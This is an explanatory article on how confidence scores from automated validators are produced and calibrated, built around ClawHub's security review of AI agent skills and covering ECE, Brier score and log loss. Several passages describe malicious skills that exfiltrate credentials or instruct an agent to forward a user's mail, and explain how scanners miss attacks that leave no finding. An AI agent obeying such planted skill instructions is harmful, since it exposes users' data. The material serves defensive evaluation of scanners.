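# Calibration of validator confidence scores and false assurance in automated content review

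## What an automated validator does and how its errors are counted

An automated validator inspects an item and returns a verdict on it, usually before any person has looked at it. Online platforms run validators on users' posts, AI developers on the text that enters and leaves their models, and software registries on the packages that people install. Many validators attach a confidence score to the verdict, which may be a number such as 0.93 or a label such as "high". Anyone who wants to rely on the verdict also needs to know what the score refers to and how often the validator errs in each direction, because the score alone doesn't show either.

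ClawHub, the public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, is a typical case. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for AI agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and send messages on a computer. The add-ons are called agent skills, and each has a page with a security review that a person can read before installing it. The review of 3 March 2026 on ClawHub's page for the skill *Skill Review* (2026) consisted of the verdict "benign", the confidence "high" and the name of the model that produced both, gpt-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The skill opens the ClawHub page of every skill on the user's machine, collects the security results and looks up more data with the user's private key for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service.

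Five checks appeared below the verdict, covering the skill's purpose, the scope of its instructions, its installation, its use of credentials and its persistence on the machine. Four were marked "ok". The fifth had a note because the user would probably have to download a browser program to run the skill. The guidance that followed was to inspect the script and its configuration file before running anything.

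The five checks are useful to this person because someone who reads code can open the script and confirm that it touches no unrelated credentials. The "high" in "benign, confidence high" is harder to use, because nothing on the page shows whether it refers to the model's certainty, the strength of its evidence, or the past accuracy of such verdicts. In a February review on ClawHub's *Moltcops Skill* (2026) page, the same model returned "benign" with "medium" confidence, with a note that it could not fully verify how the bundled script would behave when run. The label may therefore reflect how much the model managed to check, though two pages are thin evidence.

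By June 2026, the *Skill Review* on the first skill's ClawHub page no longer gave an overall confidence score. It listed six findings, each with its own percentage between 79 and 96, above a line reporting that 65 of 65 antivirus vendors considered the skill clean. The overview described a largely legitimate tool that does not fully disclose some of its behaviour, including behaviour that can alter the security findings it reports. The page gives no version number, so the code may have changed along with the review.

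### What an agent skill is

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can find and load when a task needs them. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and other companies' products now support it. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes the same design, in which the agent loads only as much of a skill as it needs.

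The central file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary language and the conditions under which they apply. Helper scripts and reference material may accompany it. Once a user has installed the skill, the agent has a short description of it. If the description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full text into its context window, the text the model works from, and follows it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, May 2026) describes the bundle as becoming part of the agent's effective program.

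A skill is hard to inspect because most of it is prose. The danger often lies in what that prose tells a capable agent to do and in whether the bundled code matches the description. OpenClaw's account of ClawHub's security process gives two examples, neither of which a virus scanner looks for. A skill may claim to summarise a user's logs while its script sends them to someone else. Another may be written in good faith but direct the agent to a command-line tool that wipes a production system if the agent sets the wrong option.

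### One submission through ClawHub's pipeline

OpenClaw rebuilt its review process more than once during 2026. In February, it announced that it would send every published skill to VirusTotal. The registry packed each skill into a ZIP file, computed the file's fingerprint and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no AI analysis of the file, the registry uploaded it, and a language model wrote a security assessment of what the code and instructions did. The registry automatically approved skills assessed as "benign", put a warning on the pages of "suspicious" ones but left them available, and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. In the same announcement, OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe.

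By the middle of the year a new submission took a longer route. A publisher uploads a bundle or links to its source, and three scanners examine it before it appears in the catalogue:

- Static analysis applies fixed rules to the text and code. The rules look for such things as dangerous commands, access to credentials, passwords written into the files, and installation from untrusted sources.
- VirusTotal collects the verdicts of roughly seventy antivirus engines and of services that rate the reputation of web addresses. It is strongest on malware that someone has already identified.
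- SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combines fixed checks with a language model that reads the skill's instructions and declared capabilities. It produces a score and a list of advisories, for instance that a skill has more authority than its purpose requires. An advisory does not block a skill by itself.

The results then go to ClawScan, the evaluation step, where an OpenAI Codex agent acts as judge. The agent reads all three outputs along with the skill's provenance, metadata and moderation history. It issues one verdict (Clean, Suspicious or Malicious) and a Skill Card, which records who published the skill, what it can do and what the review found. It also rates its confidence as high, medium or low. Koc and colleagues describe a further step, a cryptographic signature, as proposed but not yet in place. The scanners' results often conflict, so the final verdict depends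 heavily on how the judge combines them. The March review of the opening case came from an earlier arrangement, before SkillSpector was added.

The labels have also changed. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a documentation page from July 2026, lists the outcomes as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, with Pending for unfinished audits and Error for those that could not finish. A Pass means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill would have in normal use. A tool that publishes posts from a user's account may receive "Review" with "Medium" risk even if nothing about it is deceptive. ClawHub may hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing that has problems, according to OpenClaw's moderation documentation.

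The set of scanners also changes. The July release notes for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a tool that lets outsiders run the same kind of review, include a configuration that OpenClaw describes as matching production. It contains SkillSpector, the static rules and a GPT-5.5 judge, but not VirusTotal. An undated audit page for another skill, OpenClaw's *SecureClaw*, likewise has two sets of findings and no VirusTotal section. The three-scanner pipeline is best understood as the mid-2026 arrangement, so a ClawHub verdict is hard to interpret without its date.

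### From score to verdict

Most validators give each item x a risk score s(x) and compare it with a threshold t. The validator flags x when s(x) ≥ t and passes it otherwise. Raising t can only reduce the number of flags, which means fewer false alarms and more missed threats.

In content moderation, a classifier scores a post for harassment, and the platform removes posts that score above a cutoff or sends them to a human moderator. A guard model, a second model that screens a chatbot's prompts and answers, scores each message for danger, and the operator blocks those above a limit. Code scanners grade their findings by severity, and a team may refuse to release software with any finding above "medium". Detectors of AI-written text return a percentage, and a school or publisher acts on it. In ClawHub's pipeline the cutoff is less visible because the judge's prompt and the model's own reading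 replace a numerical threshold, but the result is still a verdict that either lets the skill through or does not.

OpenClaw's notes for the ClawScan tool include a sample report that shows how a threshold affects what gets blocked. The report covers a skill that the security firm Trail of Bits deliberately made malicious. The skill offers to summarise a spreadsheet file but also prints every environment variable on the machine, and these often contain passwords and keys. A scanner from Cisco rates the skill safe, with no findings. SkillSpector gives it a score of 31, a severity of "medium" and the recommendation "caution". Blocking scores of 30 or higher would stop this skill, but blocking only scores of 50 or higher would let it through. The sample illustrates the report format and doesn't measure how either scanner performs in general.

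### The four outcomes

A check that gives one of two verdicts on items that are either harmful or harmless has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful item is a true positive, and flagging a harmless one is a false positive, or false alarm. Passing a harmless item is a true negative, and passing a harmful one is a false negative, or miss. The Cisco result in the sample report would be a miss.

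Sorting real items into these four groups requires some decisions in advance, including how to count intermediate verdicts and failed or missing scans. ClawHub's "suspicious" verdict is advice to review a skill before trusting it, and under the February rules such a skill stayed available. Koc and colleagues count a scanner as positive when its status is suspicious or malicious, and the worked example below does the same. They count failed and missing scans as non-positive, which is reasonable for comparing scanners but can mislead an operator who is counting threats. When a malicious skill reaches users because its scan crashed, no validator has passed it, so an operator should count such cases separately.

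Whether a verdict counts as an error also depends on how harm is defined. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that ClawHub labelled malicious because it openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The victim of such a skill may be someone other than the person who installs it. The verdict is a false alarm if harm means damage to the installer, but correct under a registry policy against distributing abuse tools.

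Finally, a validator's verdicts have to be checked against labels from another source. Scoring ClawScan against its own verdicts, for example, would give it a perfect record. Koc and colleagues call ClawHub's verdicts "silver" labels, meaning automated decisions that are useful in practice but that no human reviewer has confirmed.

### The rates, on an example of 10,000 skills

Suppose publishers submit 10,000 skills to a registry, of which 100 (1%) are malicious, and the validator flags 60 of the malicious skills and 198 of the harmless ones. These figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates for ClawHub or any other registry.

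| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 60 (true positives) | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table, and each divides one count by another:

- Prevalence is the share of harmful items among everything submitted: 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful items that pass: 40 / 100, or 40%. Its complement, here 60%, is recall, the share of harmful items that the validator catches.
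- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the validator flags: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- The false omission rate is the share of passed items that are in fact harmful: 40 / 9,742, or about 0.4%.

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 40 malicious skills that passed. The miss rate divides this by all 100 malicious skills to give the share of threats that got through, while the false omission rate divides it by the 9,742 passed skills to give the share of passed skills that are threats. A registry's security team needs the miss rate to judge its defences. The false omission rate is closer to what someone looking at a single "benign" verdict needs, since that person knows only that the skill passed. With these counts, a registry could truthfully announce that more than 99% of its passed skills are harmless, even though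 two in five malicious skills reach its users.

The two figures also differ in how easily a registry can obtain them. The registry knows immediately that it flagged 258 skills and passed 9,742. It does not know that it missed 40 threats, since by definition nobody noticed them, so it does not know that there were 100 threats in total.

Calibration is how closely a validator's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, verdicts given at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. A validator can have either property without the other.

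## Establishing what the percentage refers to

Nobody can test whether a score is calibrated without knowing what it refers to, and it is often unclear what "95%" in a report refers to. The figure may be a probability, but it may also be a severity grade, a total of penalty points or a vote count, none of which has a frequency to match.

### Seven meanings of 95%

The middle column of the table assumes that the figure is accurate.

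| If 95% is the ... | a reader may conclude that ... | but not that ... |
|---|---|---|
| probability that the item is harmful | about 95 of 100 comparable items with this score are harmful | the harm would be serious |
| probability that the verdict is right | about 95 of 100 verdicts with this score are correct | the validator catches 95% of threats |
| confidence in one finding | the behaviour in the finding is very probably there | the behaviour is malicious, or the rest of the item is clean |
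| severity of a finding | the damage would be great if the finding is real | the finding is real |
| weighted sum of findings | the item ranks above others that the same tool scored lower | any probability is 95% |
| share of engines or runs that agree | 19 in 20 gave the same answer | the answer is right |
| share of a text judged AI-written | the detector put about 95% of the text in that class | there is a 95% chance that the author used AI |

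When a validator passes an item, the probability that the verdict is right falls as the probability of harm rises. If the validator estimates the probability of harm at 0.05, its confidence in the pass is 0.95. A program that mistook one figure for the other would block the safest items and release the most dangerous.

ClawHub has three possible verdicts, "clean", "suspicious" and "malicious", so 95% confidence in "suspicious" leaves 5% for the other two without showing how it is split between them. "Suspicious" is also a piece of advice, so it doesn't simply turn out true or false. Someone has to decide what would count as a wrong "suspicious" verdict before anyone can check the confidence attached to it.

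A finding can be certain even when the item is harmless. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study of six skill scanners, describes clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user. The skill was blocked for sending its API key, a kind of password for software, to the ClawCall service. That service had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login. A finding that the skill sends a credential over the network would deserve at least 95% confidence, but it would not be a reason to block the skill.

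Percentages based on votes need similar care. In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation showed how ClawHub summarised VirusTotal's results, using the example of a skill that two of 64 antivirus vendors rated malicious, one suspicious and 61 clean. A careful user would still avoid that skill, even though 95% of vendors rated it clean. In the preview of the ClawHub dataset that Koc and colleagues published, the count of engines returning "harmless" is always zero, while the count returning "undetected" is mostly in the sixties. A "clean" vote therefore probably means only that the vendor found nothing in the skill.

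AI-text detectors report another kind of percentage. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, has described its figure since 2023 as the share of a document's prose that its model classes as AI-generated. A figure of 95% for a 2,000-word essay means that the model classed about 1,900 words as AI-generated. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean low confidence, since the model may have classed only two paragraphs as AI-generated, but with near certainty.

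### How the numbers arise

A language model can supply a probability directly. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To get a confidence score, the operator asks a question with two permitted answers, such as "Is this skill harmful? Answer Yes or No", and reads off the logits z of both. Keeping only these two and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives

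confidence in "No" = e^z(No) / (e^z(No) + e^z(Yes)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(No) − z(Yes)))

If the logit is 7 for "No" and 4 for "Yes", then e^7 is about 1,097 and e^4 is about 55, so the probability of "No" is 1,097 / 1,152, or about 95%. This percentage depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 3 here. A gap of 2 would give 88% and a gap of 4 would give 98%.

The rescaling discards everything else the model might have written, so the reported figure is 95% however probable the other tokens were. If their exponentials add up to another 1,150, the model assigned about 48% of the probability to "No", about 2% to "Yes", and the remaining 50% to other openings, perhaps the start of "It depends".

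This 95% is the probability the model gives to the next word after a particular prompt. It may track how often such items are harmless, but only a comparison with labelled items can show whether it does. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer mostly follows from that reasoning, so the figure reflects how strongly the reasoning favours one answer.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a label. The model then generates the digits "95" the same way it generates the rest of its text, and they need not come from a calculation. The prompt can define the scale, for instance by stating that 95 means one wrong verdict in twenty, but the model's numbers may not match that definition.

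An operator can also run the same check several times and report how often the answers agree. With three runs and two possible verdicts, the majority's share can only be 67% or 100%, and a figure of exactly 95% requires at least twenty runs. Some tools show agreement and confidence separately. A skill report from the security company Mondoo gives 90% confidence to a finding that all three passes of its scanner confirmed, so that confidence figure isn't simply the share of passes that agree.

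Agreement between repeated runs measures how stable a verdict is, and that stability can be poor. Yang and colleagues ran four scanners three times each on the same skills, using the language model Qwen3.6 throughout. On a set of skills collected from public registries, the three verdicts were not unanimous for 64.3% of skills with Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, 57.4% with SkillSpector and 16.3% with Cisco's skill-scanner. In most settings the overall accuracy score barely changed between runs, so a stable benchmark score is not evidence that the verdict on a particular skill is stable. Runs can also agree and still be wrong, because runs of one model with one prompt share blind spots and will all miss an attack that the scanner cannot recognise.

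Finally, a program can add or subtract points by a fixed rule. Several skill scanners do this, and their rules differ enough that the same number can mean opposite things.

### Scoring rules in deployed tools

According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one. The scanner multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. Its recommendation is "safe" for scores up to 20, "caution" for scores from 21 to 50, and "do not install" for anything higher. One high and two medium findings therefore total 45 points, which results in "caution". In a skill with an executable script, the same findings total 58.5 points, which results in "do not install".

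Under these rules, a score of 95 can come from one critical, one high and two medium findings, or from nineteen low ones. The scale stops at 100, so a skill with several serious problems can also get the same score as one with many small ones. OpenClaw mentions a skill with 173 SkillSpector findings that ClawHub's judge still labelled suspicious rather than malicious.

SkillSpector uses confidence earlier, when it decides which findings to score. According to Yang and colleagues, a language model reviews the findings and keeps those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. Under the published rule, a high-severity finding kept at 0.61 then adds the same 25 points as one kept at 0.99.

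NVIDIA's sample report gives a skill a score of 78 out of 100 and gives its two findings confidences of 94% and 89%. Both findings concern a script that collects environment variables and sends them to a server. If the findings were independent, there would be an 84% chance that both are real and a 99% chance that at least one is. Findings about the same script are hardly independent, and neither figure matches the skill's score of 78 anyway.

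However, the published points don't reproduce the sample scores. Two high findings and a script should give 65, not 78. In OpenClaw's sample report on the deliberately malicious spreadsheet skill, one high and one medium finding should give at least 35, but the score is 31. The samples may only be illustrations, but anyone interpreting the number should still check the formula in the installed version.

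A high score is good on AI-Infra-Guard's scale, whereas a 95 from SkillSpector falls in the worst band. OpenClaw's documentation shows that AI-Infra-Guard had replaced VirusTotal on the audit pages for skills by November 2026. The scanner starts from 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding according to its severity. It gives no final verdict, and Yang and colleagues chose to treat a score of 60 or less as a block. One high-severity finding or two medium ones are enough to bring the score down to that level. A medium finding must therefore subtract at least 20 points, so a skill that scores 95 can have only minor findings.

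The scanner skillscan-security gives each match a severity and a confidence. It works entirely by rules, without a language model, so the confidence presumably comes from whoever wrote the rule. Under the strict policy that Yang and colleagues tested, findings with a confidence below 0.75 don't count towards blocking, however severe they are. The scanner blocks a skill if one of the remaining findings matches a designated rule or if their combined score reaches 70. Cisco's skill-scanner uses no combined score and blocks a skill for a single finding rated high or critical.

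JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* documents a scanner that companies can run on skills before their developers download them. The scanner classes a skill as malicious when it finds "high-confidence proof of malicious behavior", and as suspicious when the behaviour could be harmless depending on context the scanner lacks. Each finding has its own severity and confidence. The scanner reports a safe skill as "No vulnerabilities detected", so the term "high-confidence" applies only to proof of malice.

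JFrog then translates "malicious" into critical severity and "suspicious" into high severity, so that customers' existing blocking rules work on skills. As a result, severity partly reflects the strength of the evidence. A suspicious skill ranks lower than a malicious one because the scanner can't determine its purpose, although it could do just as much damage.

Content moderation services often score each category of content separately. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, its moderation endpoint gave each category, such as harassment or violence, a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the input violated OpenAI's policy on that category. A forum with stricter or looser rules therefore can't treat a harassment score of 0.95 as the probability that a post breaks the forum's own rules. OpenAI also warned that policies built on these scores may need recalibration as it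 updates the model.

### ClawHub's "high", "medium" and "low"

Most skills on ClawHub's *Skill Review* page are rated "high" confidence. Koc and colleagues report that the reviewing model gave high confidence on 87.1% of 67,453 skills (about 58,800), medium on 12.5% (about 8,400) and low on 0.4% (about 270). These shares cover all verdicts together. Clean verdicts made up 61.9% of the total, so even if every suspicious and malicious skill was rated "high", at least 79% of clean skills were too, and the label does little to distinguish one clean skill from another.

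ClawHub's public documentation doesn't define the confidence labels. OpenClaw's page on security audits explains each audit status and risk level but not what confidence means. The dataset card by Koc and colleagues describes the field only as "ClawScan confidence when present". If a definition exists, it is probably in the prompt and output format that OpenClaw bundles with the judge. The judge writes its verdict as a structured file, so the label is most likely a word the model fills in when prompted.

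Rows in the dataset suggest that the model uses the labels for several different things:

- One skill got "clean" with low confidence because its files were missing from the workspace. The model had nothing to inspect, and it passed the skill on the absence of any malicious signal.
- A tool for downloading videos got "suspicious" with medium confidence. The model called it "not clearly malicious" but noted that it can send a user's media to a remote service, so the doubt seems to concern how to judge known behaviour.
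- A tool for managing a film collection got "suspicious" with high confidence, although the summary describes it as not malicious. It can delete media files, and the model was apparently confident that someone should review it.
- A tool for publishing articles got "clean" with high confidence, while SkillSpector gave it 100 points and the severity "critical". The two results are compatible if SkillSpector scored the tool's power and the judge considered whether it was honest about that power.

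Low confidence in the missing-files case reflects a lack of evidence, but a reader who sees only the label can't distinguish it from low confidence after the model has processed every file.

The confidence label may even belong to a different verdict from the one displayed. ClawHub's *ClawLens* page describes a plugin that records an agent's tool calls. ClawScan had found signs of prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a language model) in it and required human review "even though the model response was benign". Any confidence the model attached to "benign" would not measure whether requiring review was right.

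### Threats for which there is no finding

Suppose a skill contains a script that collects passwords and an instruction for the agent to forward the user's mail to a stranger. A scanner with a rule for the script but none for the instruction reports one finding, with 95% confidence. The finding is correct, and across many skills such findings may be correct exactly 95% of the time. If the attacker deletes the script, the agent still forwards the mail, but the scanner reports no finding and so has nothing to assign a confidence to.

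A finding's confidence score is the probability that the reported behaviour is present, given that the scanner reported it. Someone reading a pass result needs a different probability, which is the chance that something harmful is present given that the scanner reported nothing that led to a block. Averaging the confidence scores of findings, or making each score more accurate, gives no information about threats that produced no finding.

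Summed scores make this easy to overlook because an empty list of findings still yields a number. SkillSpector gives a skill without findings a score of 0 and the recommendation "safe", while AI-Infra-Guard gives it 100. Each scanner gives the same score whether it examined the whole skill and there was nothing to find, or it could not recognise the threat.

A short or empty list can also result from filtering. SkillSpector's review step drops findings below 0.6, and ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from its summary. A July 2026 version of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation adds a description of a file of accepted findings, which the scanner leaves out of both the report and the score. In that version, the scanner can also run as a server that other programs call, and its replies include the scan mode. NVIDIA added the mode so that nobody mistakes a low score from a run without the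 language model for a clean full scan. The scan mode is more useful for judging a pass than the confidence figures beside it, because it indicates what kind of inspection took place.

### Questions for the validator's maker

Documentation seldom settles all of these points, so whoever relies on a score should put them to the maker:

- What event does the score refer to, and what would someone have to observe to conclude that it had not happened? If there is no such event, the score may still rank items usefully, but nobody can calibrate it.
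- Does a high number mean danger or safety, and does that depend on the verdict?
- Does the score belong to the whole item, to the verdict or to a single finding? What does the report show when there are no findings?
- How does the number arise? If a model writes it, what definition of the scale does the prompt contain? If a rule adds up points, what is the formula in the installed version?
- Which findings does the validator drop, hide or suppress before it computes the score, and can the operator see them?
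- Can a rule or a person change the verdict after the model has given its confidence, and what happens to the confidence then?
- Which files or parts of an item did the validator not inspect, and does the report list them?
- How often does the verdict change when the same version examines the same item again?
- Which model, prompt and rules produced the score, and does the maker announce changes to them?
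- Has the maker compared the scores with outcomes, on which items, and who labelled those items?

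## Measuring whether the scores are calibrated

If a validator's maker has never compared its scores with outcomes, the operator can do so with a set of labelled items, as long as the score refers to something that can turn out true or false. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on which items are in the test, who labels them and how the operator groups the scores.

### The definition

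Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work on AI systems uses. A system is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. The vertical bar stands for "given that". If the score estimates the probability of harm instead, the condition becomes P(harmful | score = p) = p.

Calibration can't be measured exactly, because a score can take any value between 0 and 1 and a test may contain only one verdict with a confidence of 0.8137. The usual solution is to group verdicts with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its verdicts that were correct.

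Calibration is defined over all the items that a validator receives, so a change in traffic can make an unchanged validator miscalibrated. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study this problem in language models that grade other models' answers. They prove that labelled items from the old traffic, even combined with unlabelled items from the new traffic, cannot guarantee calibration on the new traffic without further assumptions. A registry that starts to receive a different kind of skill therefore needs labelled examples of that kind.

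### Running the test

1. Draw a random sample of recent submissions, leaving out anything that served to tune the validator. Have reviewers label each item as harmful or harmless without seeing the validator's verdict.
2. Run the version of the validator that is in use and record the verdict and score for each item. Count crashes and missing scores separately.
3. Sort the verdicts into bins by score.
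4. In each bin, compare the mean confidence with the share of verdicts that are right.
5. Calculate an interval for each share, to see whether chance could explain the difference.

A confidence label such as "high" has no numerical value to compare with accuracy. The operator can still report how often "high" verdicts are right, but most validators' documentation doesn't include this figure.

Public test sets come with labels, but they often contain a far higher share of harmful items than live traffic does. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) deliberately uses about equal numbers of harmful and benign items, so that a model can't score well by flagging everything. This balance is useful for comparing models, but it distorts measurements of calibration. The validator in the example of 10,000 skills catches 60% of malicious skills and flags 2% of harmless ones. On a test set split evenly between the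 two, 97% of its flags would be right, but in the registry, where 1% of skills are malicious, only 23% would be. If it reported 97% confidence in each flag, it would be well calibrated on the test set but badly overconfident in the registry.

If a random sample contains too few harmful items, an operator can add more. The calculation must then weight each item so that harmful items count only as much as they do in live traffic, and the added items must resemble the threats that arrive there.

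### A test of 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a test produces these results:

| Verdicts | Mean confidence | Share right | 95% interval for the share | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 94% | 92–96% | 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 |
| 250 | 90% | 80% | 75–84% | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 |
| 150 | 70% | 60% | 52–67% | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 85.4% | | 0.064 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how far a sample proportion may be from the true one. The mean confidence lies above the interval in all three bins, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

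A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated validator's points lie on the diagonal. Here all three points fall below it, so the validator is overconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many verdicts each bin contains. A histogram underneath can show those counts.

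The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Guo and colleagues adopt it from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of verdicts, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. In the example, ECE is 0.064, so stated confidence and accuracy differ by 6.4 percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.10.

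*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports a signed overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether a validator is overconfident or underconfident, as ECE does not. Here the gap is 0.918 − 0.854 = 0.064, the same as ECE, because the validator is overconfident in every bin. If 80% of the verdicts in the lowest bin had been right instead of 60%, ECE would still be 0.064, but the gap would shrink to 0.034 because underconfidence in that bin would offset some of the overconfidence in the others.

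Siddiq and colleagues also measure a "false trust" rate, the share of all items on which the system is wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8. If every verdict in the two upper bins meets that threshold, the rate is 86 in 1,000, or 8.6%. An operator who reviews only low-confidence verdicts will miss these errors.

### Accuracy on harmful items

The 600 verdicts in the top bin deserve the closest look, since people are least likely to check them. Suppose that 560 of the items are harmless and 40 are harmful:

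| | Passed | Flagged | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 harmless items | 554 | 6 | 98.9% |
| 40 harmful items | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| All 600 items | 584 | 16 | 94% |

The validator is correct on 94% of these items but only 25% of the harmful ones. If its mean confidence is 98% for both classes, it is slightly underconfident on harmless items and overconfident by 73 points on harmful ones. The overall figure does not show this difference because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 14 to 1.

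Class-conditional calibration compares confidence with accuracy separately for truly harmful and truly harmless items. Hu reports ECE this way alongside the pooled figure. The split also matters in medicine, where *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) found much larger calibration errors for patients who had a condition than for those who did not. The difference persisted regardless of the number or type of bins.

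A perfectly calibrated validator can still show a large gap between confidence and accuracy on harmful items if a small opposite gap on the far more numerous harmless items offsets it. This is possible because calibration does not require confidence to match accuracy within each true class. The class-conditional figures show whether the errors fall on harmful or harmless items. They are closely related to the miss rate, which in this bin is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

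Someone reading a verdict doesn't know the true class, but does know whether the validator passed or flagged the item. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that a calibration test should use that information:

P(correct | confidence = p, verdict = v) = p

Their example has two diagnoses, each given to half of the patients with 60% confidence. One is right for 20% of the patients who receive it and the other for 100%. Together they are right 60% of the time, so the ordinary ECE is zero, although the stated confidence is off by 40 points for every patient.

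In the top bin above, 94.9% of passes (554 of 584) are right, compared with 62.5% of flags (10 of 16). The stated 98% is somewhat too high for a pass and far too high for a flag. Operators should test passes and flags separately, because people act on them differently.

### A constant-score validator

Calibration alone can't show that a validator detects anything. If 1% of submissions are harmful, a validator that passes everything and always reports "99% safe" is right 99% of the time. All its scores fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even though it misses every harmful submission.

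The same trick works on a real system. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced all of a widely used image classifier's confidence scores with a single number, its average accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On another 40,000 images, the classifier's ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the three standard correction methods they tested. Its accuracy stayed at 85.14% because its choices had not changed, but its scores no longer distinguished easy images from hard ones.

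An operator who looks only at ECE and accuracy would think this was an improvement. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers focus on these two measures, and they recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule as well.

### Brier score and log loss

A proper scoring rule penalizes each forecast so that the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when it states its best estimate of the probability. The two most common are the Brier score and log loss.

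The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability that item i is harmful, and y_i is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Zero is a perfect score. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out how the score splits into three parts, a result that Murphy published in 1973:

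Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin. Despite the name, a low value is good, and perfect calibration gives zero.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each bin and the overall frequency. It is high if the scores separate items with different risks, and zero if all items get the same score.
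- Uncertainty is o × (1 − o), where o is the overall frequency of harm. It depends on the items and not on the validator.

The split is exact when all the scores in a bin are the same. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that other strictly proper scores split in the same way.

Among the 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, this exposes the constant validator when it is compared with the validator that flags 60 malicious and 198 harmless skills. In this example, the second validator gives every flagged skill a 30% probability of harm and every passed skill 1%.

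| | Constant validator | Validator that flags 258 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.00015 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.00131 |
| Uncertainty | 0.00990 | 0.00990 |
| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00874 |
| Log loss | 0.056 | 0.042 |

The constant validator has a better ECE than the other validator but a worse Brier score and log loss. All Brier scores are small when harm is rare, so its score of 0.0099 can look excellent to a reader who knows only that zero is perfect. Dividing each Brier score by the uncertainty term provides a benchmark. The result is 1.00 for the constant validator and 0.88 for the other, which is better but still far from zero.

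If the validator that flags 258 skills gave them a probability of 50% instead of 30%, it would still catch the same 60 threats, but its Brier score would rise to 0.0105, worse than the constant validator's. In the decomposition, the reliability term rises to 0.00188 while resolution stays at 0.00131. The confidence scores therefore still separate the skills, but their values are wrong, and an operator can correct them.

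Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the validator gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors. A harmful item that the validator considers 99% safe adds 4.6 to the sum, and one that it considers 99.99% safe adds 9.2, while the Brier penalties are 0.98 and almost 1. A validator that gives a harmful item zero probability of harm has an infinite log loss, so evaluators often cap the scores just short of 0 and 1. Log loss suits an operator who worries most about confident misses, but a single mislabelled item can strongly affect the result.

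Both measures got worse for the image classifier with the constant score in Chidambaram and Ge's test. Its log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45, and its Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275.

In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system. They say that a miscalibrated system can be more useful than a calibrated one, that proper scores already cover both calibration and discrimination, and that calibration measures are useful only for showing developers whether the scores need correction. Their argument is convincing for choosing between two validators, but less so for someone who has to use another company's scanner as it is. That person can't correct the scores inside the product, but could use a reliability diagram to see how far to discount a stated confidence of 98%.

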